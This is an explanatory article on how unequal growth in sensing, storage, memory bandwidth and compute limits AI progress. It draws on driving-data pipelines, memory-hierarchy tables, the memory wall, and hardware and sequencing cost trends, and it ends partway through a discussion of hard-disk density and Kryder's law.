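# Uneven growth of sensing, storage and compute as a limit on AI progress

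## What do sensing, storage and compute each do for AI, and when is one of them a bottleneck?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from recorded data, which requires sensing, storage and compute. Sensing turns events in the world into data, through cameras, laboratory instruments, gene sequencers and people writing things down. Storage keeps the data, while memory, which is faster and smaller, holds what a processor is currently working on. Compute is the capacity to do arithmetic on the data, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication.

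Sensing, storage and compute have all improved for decades, but at different rates. An AI system needs all three at once, so whichever lags can limit the other two, and spending more on those two then does little to improve the system.

### One driving video, from camera to car

A self-driving car shows every step that data goes through. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip designer NVIDIA, describes a model that takes in video from a car's cameras and produces a path for the next six seconds, with a short written reason for it. NVIDIA collected 80,000 hours of driving for the project in 25 countries, from cars with seven cameras each. An hour of driving takes an hour to record however good the camera is, so one car would have needed about nine years of nonstop driving. The only way to collect the data faster was to use more cars.

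The recordings then go to storage. In NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, a public sample of such data, each clip has a file for every camera, one for a laser scanner that measures distance, and records of the car's own motion. The collection it comes from has 306,152 clips of about 20 seconds each, or 1,700 hours in total. If compressed video takes 5 megabits per second per camera, about the rate of a high-definition film stream, seven cameras fill 16 gigabytes (GB) an hour. At that rate, 80,000 hours take up about 1.3 million GB, or some forty large hard disks, not counting backups.

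To train the model, computers read clips from storage into memory, shrink the pictures and cut them into tokens, the small chunks that a model handles as single units. In *Alpamayo-R1* an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. *X-Foresight* (2026), another driving project, turned 280,000 hours of seven-camera video into 13.8 trillion tokens, or nearly 14,000 for each second of driving. *TuringPAI* (2026) describes a model that the Chinese carmaker XPeng trained on about 298,000 hours, so the current scale is roughly 300,000 hours.

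The processor combines the tokens with the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, to predict the car's path. It compares this prediction with the path the car took, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and moves on to the next clip. It periodically saves the weights to storage. Other results are stored too, such as the explanations that people and AI models wrote together for 700,000 video segments, which NVIDIA fed back into training.

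In the finished car, data takes a much shorter path, going from camera to memory to processor and out to the steering in 99 milliseconds. The cameras can easily supply more data than the processor can use. At 160 tokens per image, seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for each moment of driving, and the model processes several moments together. *Alpamayo-R1* says that token counts like these rule out real-time operation. The tested model used two of the seven cameras.

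### The ladder from chip to disk

No single storage device is fast, large and cheap, so computers arrange several kinds in a hierarchy and move data to the faster levels when the processor needs it. Each level has a capacity (how many bytes it holds), a bandwidth (how many bytes it moves per second once they are flowing) and a latency (how long the first byte takes to arrive).

The top level is SRAM, memory built into the processor chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts its bandwidth at tens of terabytes per second (a terabyte, TB, is 1,000 GB). The next level is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Ordinary DRAM, a computer's main memory, is further away on the circuit board. Flash drives and then hard disks are the levels below it.

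The table's figures for HBM, DRAM and flash come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* by two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026), who call them ballpark values. The DRAM price, and the estimate that SRAM costs at least a hundred times as much per byte, come from *The Memory Wall*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (Zhang, Mailthody and colleagues, 2025) reports that hard disks handle 100 to 200 separate accesses a second, which implies the table's latency of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The SRAM size, the disk's size and bandwidth, and the prices of flash and disk are round figures for typical products.

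| Rung | Size of one unit | Bandwidth | Latency | Time to read it all | Price per GB before 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on the processor | tens of megabytes | tens of TB/s | nanoseconds | microseconds | $300 or more |
| HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 0.03 seconds | no public price |
| DRAM module (DDR5) | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 nanoseconds | 1.3 seconds | about $3 |
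| Flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of microseconds | 17 minutes | $0.05–0.10 |
| Hard disk | about 30,000 GB | about 0.3 GB/s | 5–10 milliseconds | about 28 hours | about $0.02 |

Current prices are higher. Ma and Patterson note that all memory and storage devices surged in price in 2026 because of unexpected demand.

An HBM stack and a DRAM module have similar capacity and the same latency, but the stack has 32 times the bandwidth because it sits next to the processor and exchanges data with it over about 2,000 parallel connections. Buyers pay for HBM to get this bandwidth. It matters so much because software can often hide latency by requesting data before the processor needs it, but early requests can't get more bytes per second through a full connection.

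A common rule of thumb, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats, is that each level of memory is about ten times slower and a hundred to a thousand times larger than the one above it. Real machines follow this loosely. On the A100, an NVIDIA chip from 2020, the link to the computer's ordinary DRAM is about 60 times slower than HBM. Keeping data near the processor also saves energy. Fetching a byte from DRAM takes about a hundred times the energy of fetching one on the chip, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

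Cerebras and Groq tried to do without the lower levels of the memory hierarchy by filling their chips with SRAM, which gave the chips very high bandwidth but little capacity. Language models soon outgrew the chips, and both companies later had to add external DRAM, according to Ma and Patterson.

### Memory and storage

A useful way to distinguish memory from storage is by whether the contents survive when the power goes off. SRAM, DRAM and HBM lose theirs and count as memory, while flash, hard disks and magnetic tape keep theirs and count as storage. Writers often use "memory" for both, and engineers call flash "flash memory" even though it is a storage medium. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) does the same in the sentence that explains how flash keeps its contents without power.

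The difference is also an economic one. In 1987 the computer scientists Jim Gray and Gianfranco Putzolu asked when a piece of data deserves a place in DRAM. Their answer compares two costs:

break-even interval = (drive cost per access per second) ÷ (cost of the DRAM that would hold the data)

If a $300 disk manages 150 accesses a second, each access per second costs $2. If the DRAM for one record costs half a cent, the break-even interval between reads is 400 seconds. A record is cheaper to keep in DRAM if the computer reads it more than once every 400 seconds, and cheaper to keep on disk otherwise. At 1987 prices, the break-even interval for a small record was about five minutes, which gave the five-minute rule its name.

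Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation with the costs of the processor and DRAM bandwidth included. The result was a few seconds for AI machines with flash drives designed for very many small reads. Manufacturers were still developing those drives in 2025, so the result describes the likely future boundary between memory and storage more than the current one in most data centres. If the result holds, flash will do some of the work of memory. High-bandwidth flash, a proposed device that stacks flash chips in the way HBM stacks DRAM, would blur the boundary further.

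### Finding the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the resource whose increase would raise output most, while more of the others would add little. It can be identified by adding 10% to each resource in turn, with the others held fixed, and seeing which addition raises output most.

In the simplest model, output equals the smallest of the inputs. If a project's cars record 1,000 hours of video a day, its storage can deliver 800 of those hours to the processors, and the processors can train on 500, then the project trains on 500 hours a day.

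output = min(1,000, 800, 500) = 500 hours a day

Adding ten per cent more cars or storage bandwidth changes nothing, because compute is the bottleneck. Adding ten per cent more compute raises output from 500 to 550. Doubling compute raises it only to 800, a gain of 60%, because the bottleneck then moves to storage.

Engineers use this model for real devices. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), an analysis of high-bandwidth flash, expresses the device's usable bandwidth as the minimum of six limits, including power, heat and the software's pattern of requests. Zhang and colleagues treat flash drives the same way. In their example, the drive's controller could look up addresses for 5 billion requests a second, but the flash chips can serve only tens of millions, so even a controller ten times better would not let the drive serve more requests.

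The smallest-input model is too strict when steps run one after another. If a computer spends 4 seconds loading a batch of data and then 6 seconds processing it, 10% more compute raises output by about 6%, and 10% more loading speed raises it by about 4%. Both affect output, so the test only ranks them. Inputs can also partly replace one another. Economists measure how easily they do so with the elasticity of substitution, which the smallest-input model sets to zero.

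*Alpamayo-R1* contains an experiment close to the 10% test, with bigger steps. NVIDIA trained a small model on growing amounts of video and held the number of training steps fixed. The error was the average distance, in metres, between the car's true path and the best of six predicted ones. It fell from 1.016 with 100,000 video segments to 0.880 with 500,000, an improvement of 13.4%. Quadrupling the data to 2 million segments reduced it only to 0.874, so data was the bottleneck up to half a million segments but not beyond. A separate comparison on identical data suggests that the next bottleneck was model size, and therefore compute, because going from 0.5 billion weights to 7 billion cut the error by 11%. These results are averages over all kinds of driving, and data may well still be the limit for rare and dangerous situations, where recorded examples are scarce.

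### Why a small difference in growth rates matters

Bottlenecks would matter less if the three resources improved in step. Suppose that one grows 3.0-fold every two years and another 1.6-fold. Both are growing fast, and after two years the first has gained on the second by a factor of 3.0 ÷ 1.6, or 1.875. The factor compounds, however, because the ratio of two exponentials is itself an exponential:

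gap after *t* years = (3.0 ÷ 1.6)^(*t*/2)

The gap is about 23-fold after ten years and about 540-fold after twenty, even though the slower resource has itself improved 110-fold by then.

Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, applied this reasoning to processors and DRAM. They assumed that processors were getting 80% faster each year and DRAM 7%, and that a cache, a small store of SRAM on the chip, could handle 99% of memory requests, leaving 1% to wait for DRAM. An average memory access would then take 1.52 processor cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. Since about one instruction in five uses memory, they put the wall at an average of five cycles per access, beyond which a faster processor would not finish a program sooner.

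They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of a halt in computing. *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, a critique from the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien), identifies the fixed 1% as the main error. If programs go to DRAM less often as the gap widens, the wall recedes. So a growing ratio does not by itself create a bottleneck. Whether there is one also depends on the task's arithmetic intensity, which is how much arithmetic it does for each byte it moves.

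Wulf and McKee partly answered this in advance by noting that the remedies they knew of were one-time boosts. At the rates in the example above, a technique that cuts data movement tenfold offsets the growth of the gap for a little over seven years, after which the gap is as wide as before. Holding it off for longer requires savings that keep growing.

### Three things called "growth"

Comparing sensing, storage and compute requires growth rates, but writers use "growth" for three quantities. The first is performance per device, such as the bandwidth of a single HBM stack. The second is performance per dollar. The third is the world's installed total, which can rise because factories make more of the same device.

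Memory can become more expensive per unit even as the technology improves, and the reverse can also happen, as figures from Ma and Patterson show. The bandwidth of an HBM stack rose sixteenfold between the first generation in 2013 and HBM4 in 2026, yet the price per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025 because taller stacks are harder to make. The capacity of ordinary DRAM chips has hardly grown, and a fourfold gain that once took three to six years is now taking more than ten. But a gigabyte of DRAM cost about half as much in 2025 as in 2022. Prices then surged in 2026, although the devices had not become any worse.

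Prices are also the hardest of the three to determine. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a public tracker, follows the cheapest retail offers for DRAM, flash and disks, but data centres don't buy at retail. Makers sell HBM under confidential contracts, so the tracker uses analysts' estimates for its price.

Which quantity matters depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether a processor will sit idle needs performance per device, and a laboratory with a fixed budget needs performance per dollar. For the industry as a whole, the installed total matters. In sensing, this total can grow without technical progress. For example, a carmaker that doubles the number of its cars on the road doubles its hours of video with the same cameras.

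## How fast has each of the three grown?

Compute has grown faster than memory and storage in every comparison that covers the same years and the same kind of quantity, though its lead varies widely by measure. Sensing is harder to compare because good records exist for single instruments, such as gene sequencers, but not for data capture as a whole.

### Counting the world's devices, 1986 to 2007

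*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated that between 1986 and 2007 the world's capacity for general-purpose computing grew 58% a year, two-way telecommunication 28%, storage 23% and broadcasting 6%. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) used updated data and put computing at 61%, storage at 25% and broadcasting at 7%.

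Their method was an inventory. They listed 60 technologies, from newsprint and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones, and collected figures from more than 1,100 sources on how many devices existed and what each could do:

world capacity = sum over all technologies of (number of devices × performance of one device)

Computing was measured in instructions per second, and storage in bytes after the best possible compression, so that film reels and DVDs could be counted in the same unit. The world's storage grew about 119-fold, from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 in 2007 (an exabyte is a billion GB). General-purpose computing grew roughly 20,000-fold in the same 21 years.

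Two features of the inventory limit what we can learn from it about AI. It has no statistics on how full the world's disks were, so it counts an empty disk as much as a full one. It also doesn't count memory as storage, on the assumption that the instruction counts already reflected it. The inventory therefore compares compute with storage and contains no evidence about the memory wall.

The 61% figure also leaves out most of the world's computing capacity. The capacity of chips built for one task, such as those in microwave ovens, modems and graphics cards, grew 86% a year and made up 97% of the total by 2007. From the mid-1990s, the largest share of this single-task capacity came from graphics processing units (GPUs), which researchers later used to train neural networks. The 86% figure is therefore a better guide to how fast the predecessors of today's AI hardware grew.

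Storage grew more slowly than compute but faster than communication. In 1986 the world's devices could have stored less than 1% of the information that people sent and broadcast in a year, compared with 16% in 2007.

Both versions of the inventory stop in 2007. The market researcher IDC estimated installed storage at about 6.7 zettabytes (6,700 exabytes) in 2020 and forecast growth of 19% a year to 2025. Growth from the 2007 figure to the 2020 figure averages about 27% a year. This comparison is rough, because IDC counts raw digital capacity while Hilbert and López counted compressed bytes and included paper and film, but it shows no sign of a collapse in storage growth after 2007.

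### Arithmetic and bandwidth on a single chip

World totals mix better devices with more devices. To isolate the hardware itself, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, fitted trend lines to the specifications of server hardware over 20 years. Peak arithmetic rose 3.0-fold every two years, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of interconnects, the links between chips, 1.4-fold. The square root of each figure gives the growth in one year:

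√3.0 = 1.73  √1.6 = 1.26  √1.4 = 1.18

So arithmetic grew 73% a year, memory bandwidth 26% and interconnect 18%. Over the two decades that comes to about 60,000-fold, 100-fold and 30-fold.

Part of the gain in arithmetic comes from using less precise numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Neural networks tolerate the rounding, so chipmakers added circuits for 16-bit numbers and later for 8-bit and 4-bit ones. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32 to 16 bits with more than a tenfold increase in compute. Removing a factor of ten reduces the 60,000-fold gain to 6,000-fold, or about 54% a year, which is still twice the growth rate of memory bandwidth.

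Numbers with fewer bits also move between memory and processor faster, because a connection that carries the same bytes per second delivers twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. The change to 16 bits therefore widened the gap between arithmetic and memory about fivefold rather than tenfold. Chipmakers can't keep halving the number of bits for long, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

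*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, compares growth at fixed precision across 47 chips that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. The chips' speed on 32-bit numbers doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year), while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years (19% a year). At those rates, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth widens 3.6-fold in a decade, compared with 23-fold at the rates Gholami and colleagues reported.

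The slower figure understates how much faster chips became for AI, because most AI computation no longer uses 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI found that chips with suitable circuits ran on average about 8 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, and 13 times as fast on 8-bit numbers. For NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, the factors were 15 and 30. Using fewer bits accounts for only part of the speedup. The chips also gained units dedicated to multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network, and the H100's designers focused mostly on the low-precision formats.

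Arithmetic performance has continued to grow faster than memory bandwidth in newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which came out in 2016. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as an improvement. Over the same nine years, memory bandwidth rose elevenfold, from about 0.73 to 8 TB a second, according to NVIDIA's specifications. Arithmetic performance therefore grew about 80% a year, and bandwidth about 30%.

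### Worldwide totals since 2022

Across all chips combined, the trend seems to reverse, with memory bandwidth growing faster than compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It also estimates that the memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million TB a second and is growing 4.1-fold a year. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is for quarterly sales and the second is for a cumulative total.

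The growth figures cover different periods, and the rate for compute depends on the period chosen. Sales of AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT, and the compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 alone. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the same starting year as the bandwidth figure, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It also estimates that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

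The rest of the difference probably comes from comparing a running total with new sales. Suppose a company sells 1 unit of compute in 2022 and six times as much in 2023, and its annual sales then grow 2.5-fold in each of the next two years.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold in the year | 1 | 6 | 15 | 37.5 | 3.3-fold |
| Sold since 2022 | 1 | 7 | 22 | 59.5 | 3.9-fold |

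The same sales history gives one growth rate for quarterly sales and another for the running total, and the two rates are close to Epoch AI's figures for compute and bandwidth. Epoch's compute estimate is a trend in quarterly sales. For bandwidth, Epoch multiplied each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. Its account does not specify whether the 4.1-fold annual growth is in quarterly shipments or the running total, but only the running total fits the data. NVIDIA sold about 226,000 A100 chips in the second quarter of 2022, with a combined bandwidth of about 0.45 million TB a second. If quarterly shipments had grown 4.1-fold a year from there, they would have added up to about 150 million TB a second by the autumn of 2025, twice Epoch's total.

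Chip specifications allow a fairer comparison of compute and memory bandwidth. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do as many 8-bit operations per second. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 and has about 2 TB a second of bandwidth, or 6.3 TB a second per H100-equivalent. NVIDIA's B200, on sale from late 2024, counts as 2.5 H100s and has about 8 TB a second, or 3.2 TB a second per H100-equivalent. Bandwidth per unit of compute thus halved in about three years. If compute sales grew 3.3-fold a year, bandwidth sales grew roughly 2.6-fold. This estimate uses only NVIDIA's chips, though NVIDIA has most of the market. It puts compute growth back ahead of bandwidth growth, as the single-chip trends would suggest.

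Total compute and total memory bandwidth can both grow quickly even when each chip's compute grows faster than its bandwidth, because the totals also depend on how many chips are sold. NVIDIA sold 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022 and 791,000 of their successors, the H100 and H200, in the third quarter of 2024, which is 3.5 times as many chips. Each newer chip could do 3.2 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second, so the compute sold rose elevenfold. Each had about 1.9 times the bandwidth, assuming, as Epoch does, that a quarter were H200s, so the bandwidth sold rose 6.5-fold. A buyer who is short of bandwidth can get more by buying more chips, but their processors will spend some of their time waiting for data.

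The imbalance has not worsened steadily, however. Most of the fall in bandwidth per unit of compute came with the H100. NVIDIA then sold the same processor with faster memory as the H200, and the B200 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit compute of an H100 and 2.4 times the bandwidth. (The B200's compute gain is larger for 4-bit numbers, which the H100 has no circuits for.) *AI chips*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that supports this. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The capacity index accounts for memory and the links between chips, so newer systems must have improved in ways that a count of operations doesn't measure.

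### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar spent rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers turned to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300.

Over the same years, 2023 to 2025, the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 35%, according to Ma and Patterson, so a dollar bought 14% less bandwidth each year. Together, the two trends tripled the amount of arithmetic one could buy for the price of a given amount of bandwidth. This is the most lopsided comparison between compute and memory, and also the least certain, because HBM prices are analysts' estimates and Epoch used a single representative price for most chips. For Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own use, Epoch used procurement cost, which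 makes those chips look cheaper than they would be on the open market. The price of an AI chip also includes its HBM, so expensive memory has already lowered the figure for compute per dollar.

Ordinary DRAM did better. Its price halved between 2022 and 2025, so capacity per dollar grew by about 26% a year.

Compute sold has grown threefold a year, much faster than any of these rates, because spending has grown too. Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew only 1.25-fold a year.

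### Sensing, one instrument at a time

Gene sequencing is the best-documented case. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of reading a human genome at the centres it funds. That cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, $1,200 in late 2015 and $500 in 2022. The number of genomes read per dollar therefore grew 1.8-fold a year on average, faster than any of the price trends for compute above. Growth was about 1.5-fold a year until 2007, then nearly threefold a year until 2015, while laboratories adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. From 2015 to 2022 it was less than 1.2-fold a year.

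Recorded sequences have accumulated at a similar pace. GenBank, the US government's public archive of DNA sequences, has doubled about every 18 months since 1982, which is about 1.6-fold growth a year. It holds only what scientists chose to deposit, so it excludes the large private collections.

In Earth observation, by contrast, the number of images each US Landsat satellite collects has grown by 5% a year. The programme planned for about 250 images a day from Landsat 7, launched in 1999, and gets about 750 from Landsat 9, launched in 2021. A satellite can photograph only the ground beneath it, and a Landsat passes over the same place every 16 days however good its camera is. The company Planet got more pictures by launching well over a hundred small satellites, which together photograph nearly all the world's land every day.

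Such series are hard to average into a single index of data capture because there is no obvious way to weight a genome, a satellite image and an hour of driving. Economists can average prices into an inflation rate because they weight each price by what households spend on the item. Bytes are a poor substitute for spending, since a camera with four times as many pixels produces four times as much data, before compression, from the same stretch of road.

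Sensor counts are also a poor measure of how much data is captured, because most of the several billion image sensors shipped each year go into phones, whose cameras are idle nearly all day. Hilbert and López illustrate the gap between capacity and use with four internet subscribers whose connections could carry a total of 10 megabits a second. Adjusting for the hours the subscribers report being online reduces this to 0.5, and actual traffic averages 0.3. The operators of the main telecommunications networks can measure actual traffic, but nobody can do the same for the world's cameras. Hilbert and López's inventory counts a digital camera's internal memory as storage and its signal processor as compute, but leaves out its ability to take pictures.

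IDC's estimates of the data the world creates are the nearest thing to a global figure, and writers often quote them as one. IDC put the 2020 total at 64 zettabytes and forecast growth of 23% a year to 2025. But the total includes all digital data created, captured or copied in the year, so when a million people stream a film, it includes a million copies. IDC estimates that only about one byte in ten was new, and that less than 2% of the year's data survived into 2021. The total includes recordings whether or not they are useful or available to AI developers, and it omits anything that no device records. Like Hilbert and López, IDC builds its totals from the number of devices and the typical output of each, so the growth rate depends on assumptions about how people use them.

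### The rates side by side

Growth is the factor by which each quantity multiplies in a year, so 1.25 means 25% and a figure below 1 means a decline.

| Quantity | Kind | Period | Growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | | | | |
| General-purpose computing | worldwide total | 1986–2007 | 1.61 | Hilbert and López |
| Single-task chips, including GPUs | worldwide total | 1986–2007 | 1.86 | Hilbert and López |
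| Peak server arithmetic, falling precision | per device | 20 years to the early 2020s | 1.73 | Gholami and colleagues |
| 32-bit arithmetic | per device | 2010–2023 | 1.35 | Epoch AI |
| AI chip performance | per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute sold each quarter | worldwide total | since 2022 | 3.3 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute sold each quarter | worldwide total | since 2024 | 2.5 | Epoch AI |
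| **Memory and links** | | | | |
| DRAM bandwidth | per device | 20 years to the early 2020s | 1.26 | Gholami and colleagues |
| Interconnect bandwidth | per device | 20 years to the early 2020s | 1.18 | Gholami and colleagues |
| Memory bandwidth of AI chips | per device | 2010–2023 | 1.19 | Epoch AI |
| Bandwidth of an HBM stack | per device | 2013–2026 | 1.24 | Ma and Patterson |
| HBM bandwidth | per dollar | 2023–2025 | 0.86 | Ma and Patterson |
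| HBM bandwidth shipped, running total | worldwide total | since 2022 | 4.1 | Epoch AI |
| **Storage** | | | | |
| Installed storage | worldwide total | 1986–2007 | 1.25 | Hilbert and López |
| Installed storage, forecast | worldwide total | 2020–2025 | 1.19 | IDC |
| **Sensing** | | | | |
| Human genomes sequenced | per dollar | 2001–2022 | 1.8 | Genome Research Institute |
| DNA sequences in GenBank | worldwide total | since 1982 | 1.6 | GenBank |
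| Images from one Landsat satellite | per device | 1999–2021 | 1.05 | Landsat programme |

Only rows that measure the same kind of thing over the same period can be compared. The ratio of general-purpose computing to storage grew 29% a year between 1986 and 2007. On single devices, the ratio of arithmetic speed to DRAM bandwidth grew 37% a year in the series that includes falling numerical precision and 14% a year in the series that holds precision fixed. From 2023 to 2025, the ratio of compute per dollar to HBM bandwidth per dollar grew 73% a year, but two years that ended in a shortage are a weak basis for a trend.

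## Why do the three advance at different rates?

Compute has outgrown memory and storage largely because engineers have several separate ways to speed up arithmetic but fewer ways to improve a device that holds data. Each stored bit needs something physical, such as a packet of charge or a patch of magnetised metal, that stays large enough to read back. The gap also has commercial causes, because the companies that make memory and disks have good reasons not to build too many factories.

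### Processors have several ways to get faster

For decades the main way was to shrink the transistor, the tiny switch that makes up a chip's circuits. Making a chip cost about the same however many transistors it held, so a transistor with half the area cost half as much. According to Stanford University, the cost per transistor followed this trend until about 2012 and then levelled off. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's move from its "5-nanometre" to its "3-nanometre" process (the names no longer refer to any real length) gained very little. SemiAnalysis estimated that 56% more transistors fitted into the same area, but that a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, cost 35% more:

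1.56 ÷ 1.35 = 1.16

A dollar therefore bought only about 16% more transistors, the weakest gain from a major new process in over fifty years.

Compute kept growing because AI arithmetic is simple and repetitive. Multiplying two matrices takes millions of small multiplications that don't depend on one another, so designers can fill a chip with thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. Lower precision lets them fit in more, because the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Four 8-bit multipliers take up about as much room as one 16-bit multiplier. According to Stanford University, specialised hardware of this kind is the only known way to keep improving compute per dollar and per watt.

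Buyers have also accepted hotter machines. NVIDIA's NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one cabinet that draws 120 kilowatts, about as much as 120 American homes use on average.

These methods do much less to speed up data transfer between processor and memory. Arithmetic units fill a chip's area, while most of the connections to memory run along its edge. If transistors become half as wide, four times as many arithmetic units fit on the chip, but its edge stays the same length. Chipmakers can't avoid the problem by making processor and DRAM on one piece of silicon, because the two need very different manufacturing processes.

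### Memory cells that barely shrink

SRAM shares silicon with the processor, and the two shrank together for a long time, until 3 nanometres. TSMC's logic circuits became 1.6 to 1.7 times denser in that generation, as Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reported, but the SRAM cell shrank by 5% in one version of the process and not at all in the other. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) gives the cell's area in the second version as 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at 5 nanometres. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* gives the same area at 2 nanometres. TSMC raised SRAM density by 10% there by shrinking the circuits around the cells.

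TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* attributes the gap to a technique that works only for logic. Current in these chips flows through thin upright fins of silicon, and designers shrank logic circuits by using fewer fins per transistor. The densest SRAM cells already had only one fin per transistor, so designers could not shrink them this way.

At the 2-nanometre density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 1 GB of SRAM takes up 210 square millimetres, about a quarter of the largest chip that standard equipment can print. Even the largest such chip, containing only SRAM, would hold about 4 GB, compared with 48 GB in one HBM4 stack.

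DRAM is denser because each cell needs only one transistor and a capacitor, which stores the bit as electric charge. Blocks and Files gives the area of a cell as

area = *n* × *F*²

where *F* is the size of the smallest feature and *n* depends on the layout. With *n* at 8, going from 16 to 14 nanometres reduces the area from 2,048 to 1,568 square nanometres, or 23%.

DRAM cells are hard to keep shrinking because each cell's capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to detect. The charge depends on the capacitor's surface area, so a capacitor with a narrower base has to be taller, as Semiconductor Engineering explains. *Memory Mania*, a newsletter article on the DRAM industry, reports that today's capacitors are nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide and hold just tens of thousands of electrons. The charge constantly leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.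 DRAM density once rose about 100-fold in a decade, according to SemiAnalysis, but in the decade to 2024 it only doubled.

A new layout will help for a while. Today's cells have an *n* of 6, and SemiAnalysis expects that design to last one more generation. The next design stands the transistor upright, reducing *n* to 4, which would fit up to 50% more cells into the same area. The Component Club's *Samsung Breaks the 10nm DRAM Barrier* (2026) reports a gain of 30–50% for Samsung's version. That equals four to six years of growth at the past decade's rate of 7% a year, and manufacturers can make the change only once. After that, they plan to stack DRAM cells in layers.

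### Flash grows upwards

Flash makers already stack their cells. Flash stores a bit as charge trapped inside an insulator, so it needs no tall capacitor. In 2017 a typical chip had 40 layers of cells, according to *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017). *Storage Media Update* (DSHR's Blog, 2020) describes a chip with 176 layers. Manufacturers have since passed 230, and TechInsights lists plans for 400 and 800.

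Stacking layers of memory cells is cheap as long as one manufacturing step forms the cells in all of them. The manufacturer deposits the layers and then etches holes through all of them at once. Very deep holes are hard to etch, so a tall chip needs this process twice, for example once for the first 64 layers and again for the next 64. The second pass adds bits but costs nearly as much as the first.

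Fontana and colleagues measure this effect by comparing density with price. If a given area of storage always costs the same, then

yearly fall in cost per bit = *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

where *g* is the yearly growth in density. Flash density was growing 33% a year, so the cost per bit should have fallen by 25%. In the three years to 2016 it fell by 20%, which means that each unit of area was getting about 6% more expensive every year.

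### Hard disks and Kryder's law

Hard disks used to improve faster than chips. *Kryder's Law*, a 2005 Scientific American profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, reported that disks had gone from about 100 million bits per square inch to 110 billion in a decade and a half. That is roughly a 1,000-fold gain, or about 58% a year. Moore's law gives only a 180-fold gain over 15 years if the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The profile compared disks with a doubling every 18 months and called that a snail's pace, but that rate also gives a 1,000-fold gain in 15 years. The size of the disks' lead therefore depends on which version of Moore's law one uses.

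Density matters so much because a drive's motor, casing and electronics cost about the same however much data the drive holds. DSHR's Blog (2013), by the engineer David Rosenthal, attributes about three-quarters of the historical fall in cost per byte to density.

Kryder expected the trend to last. In a 2007 talk, Kryder calculated that growth of 40% a year would bring disks to 50 terabits per square inch by about 2026. Two years later Kryder and Chang Soo Kim of Carnegie Mellon University projected what a small drive with two disks would hold in 2020. Many later accounts, including The Register's *Kryder's law craps out*, give their figure as 40 TB, at a price of about $40. But *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, has "more than 14 TB" for the same price. The arithmetic supports the lower figure, since a typical drive held 500 GB in 2009:

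500 GB × 1.4¹⁰ = 14,500 GB

To reach 40 TB by 2020, capacity would have had to grow by about 55% a year.

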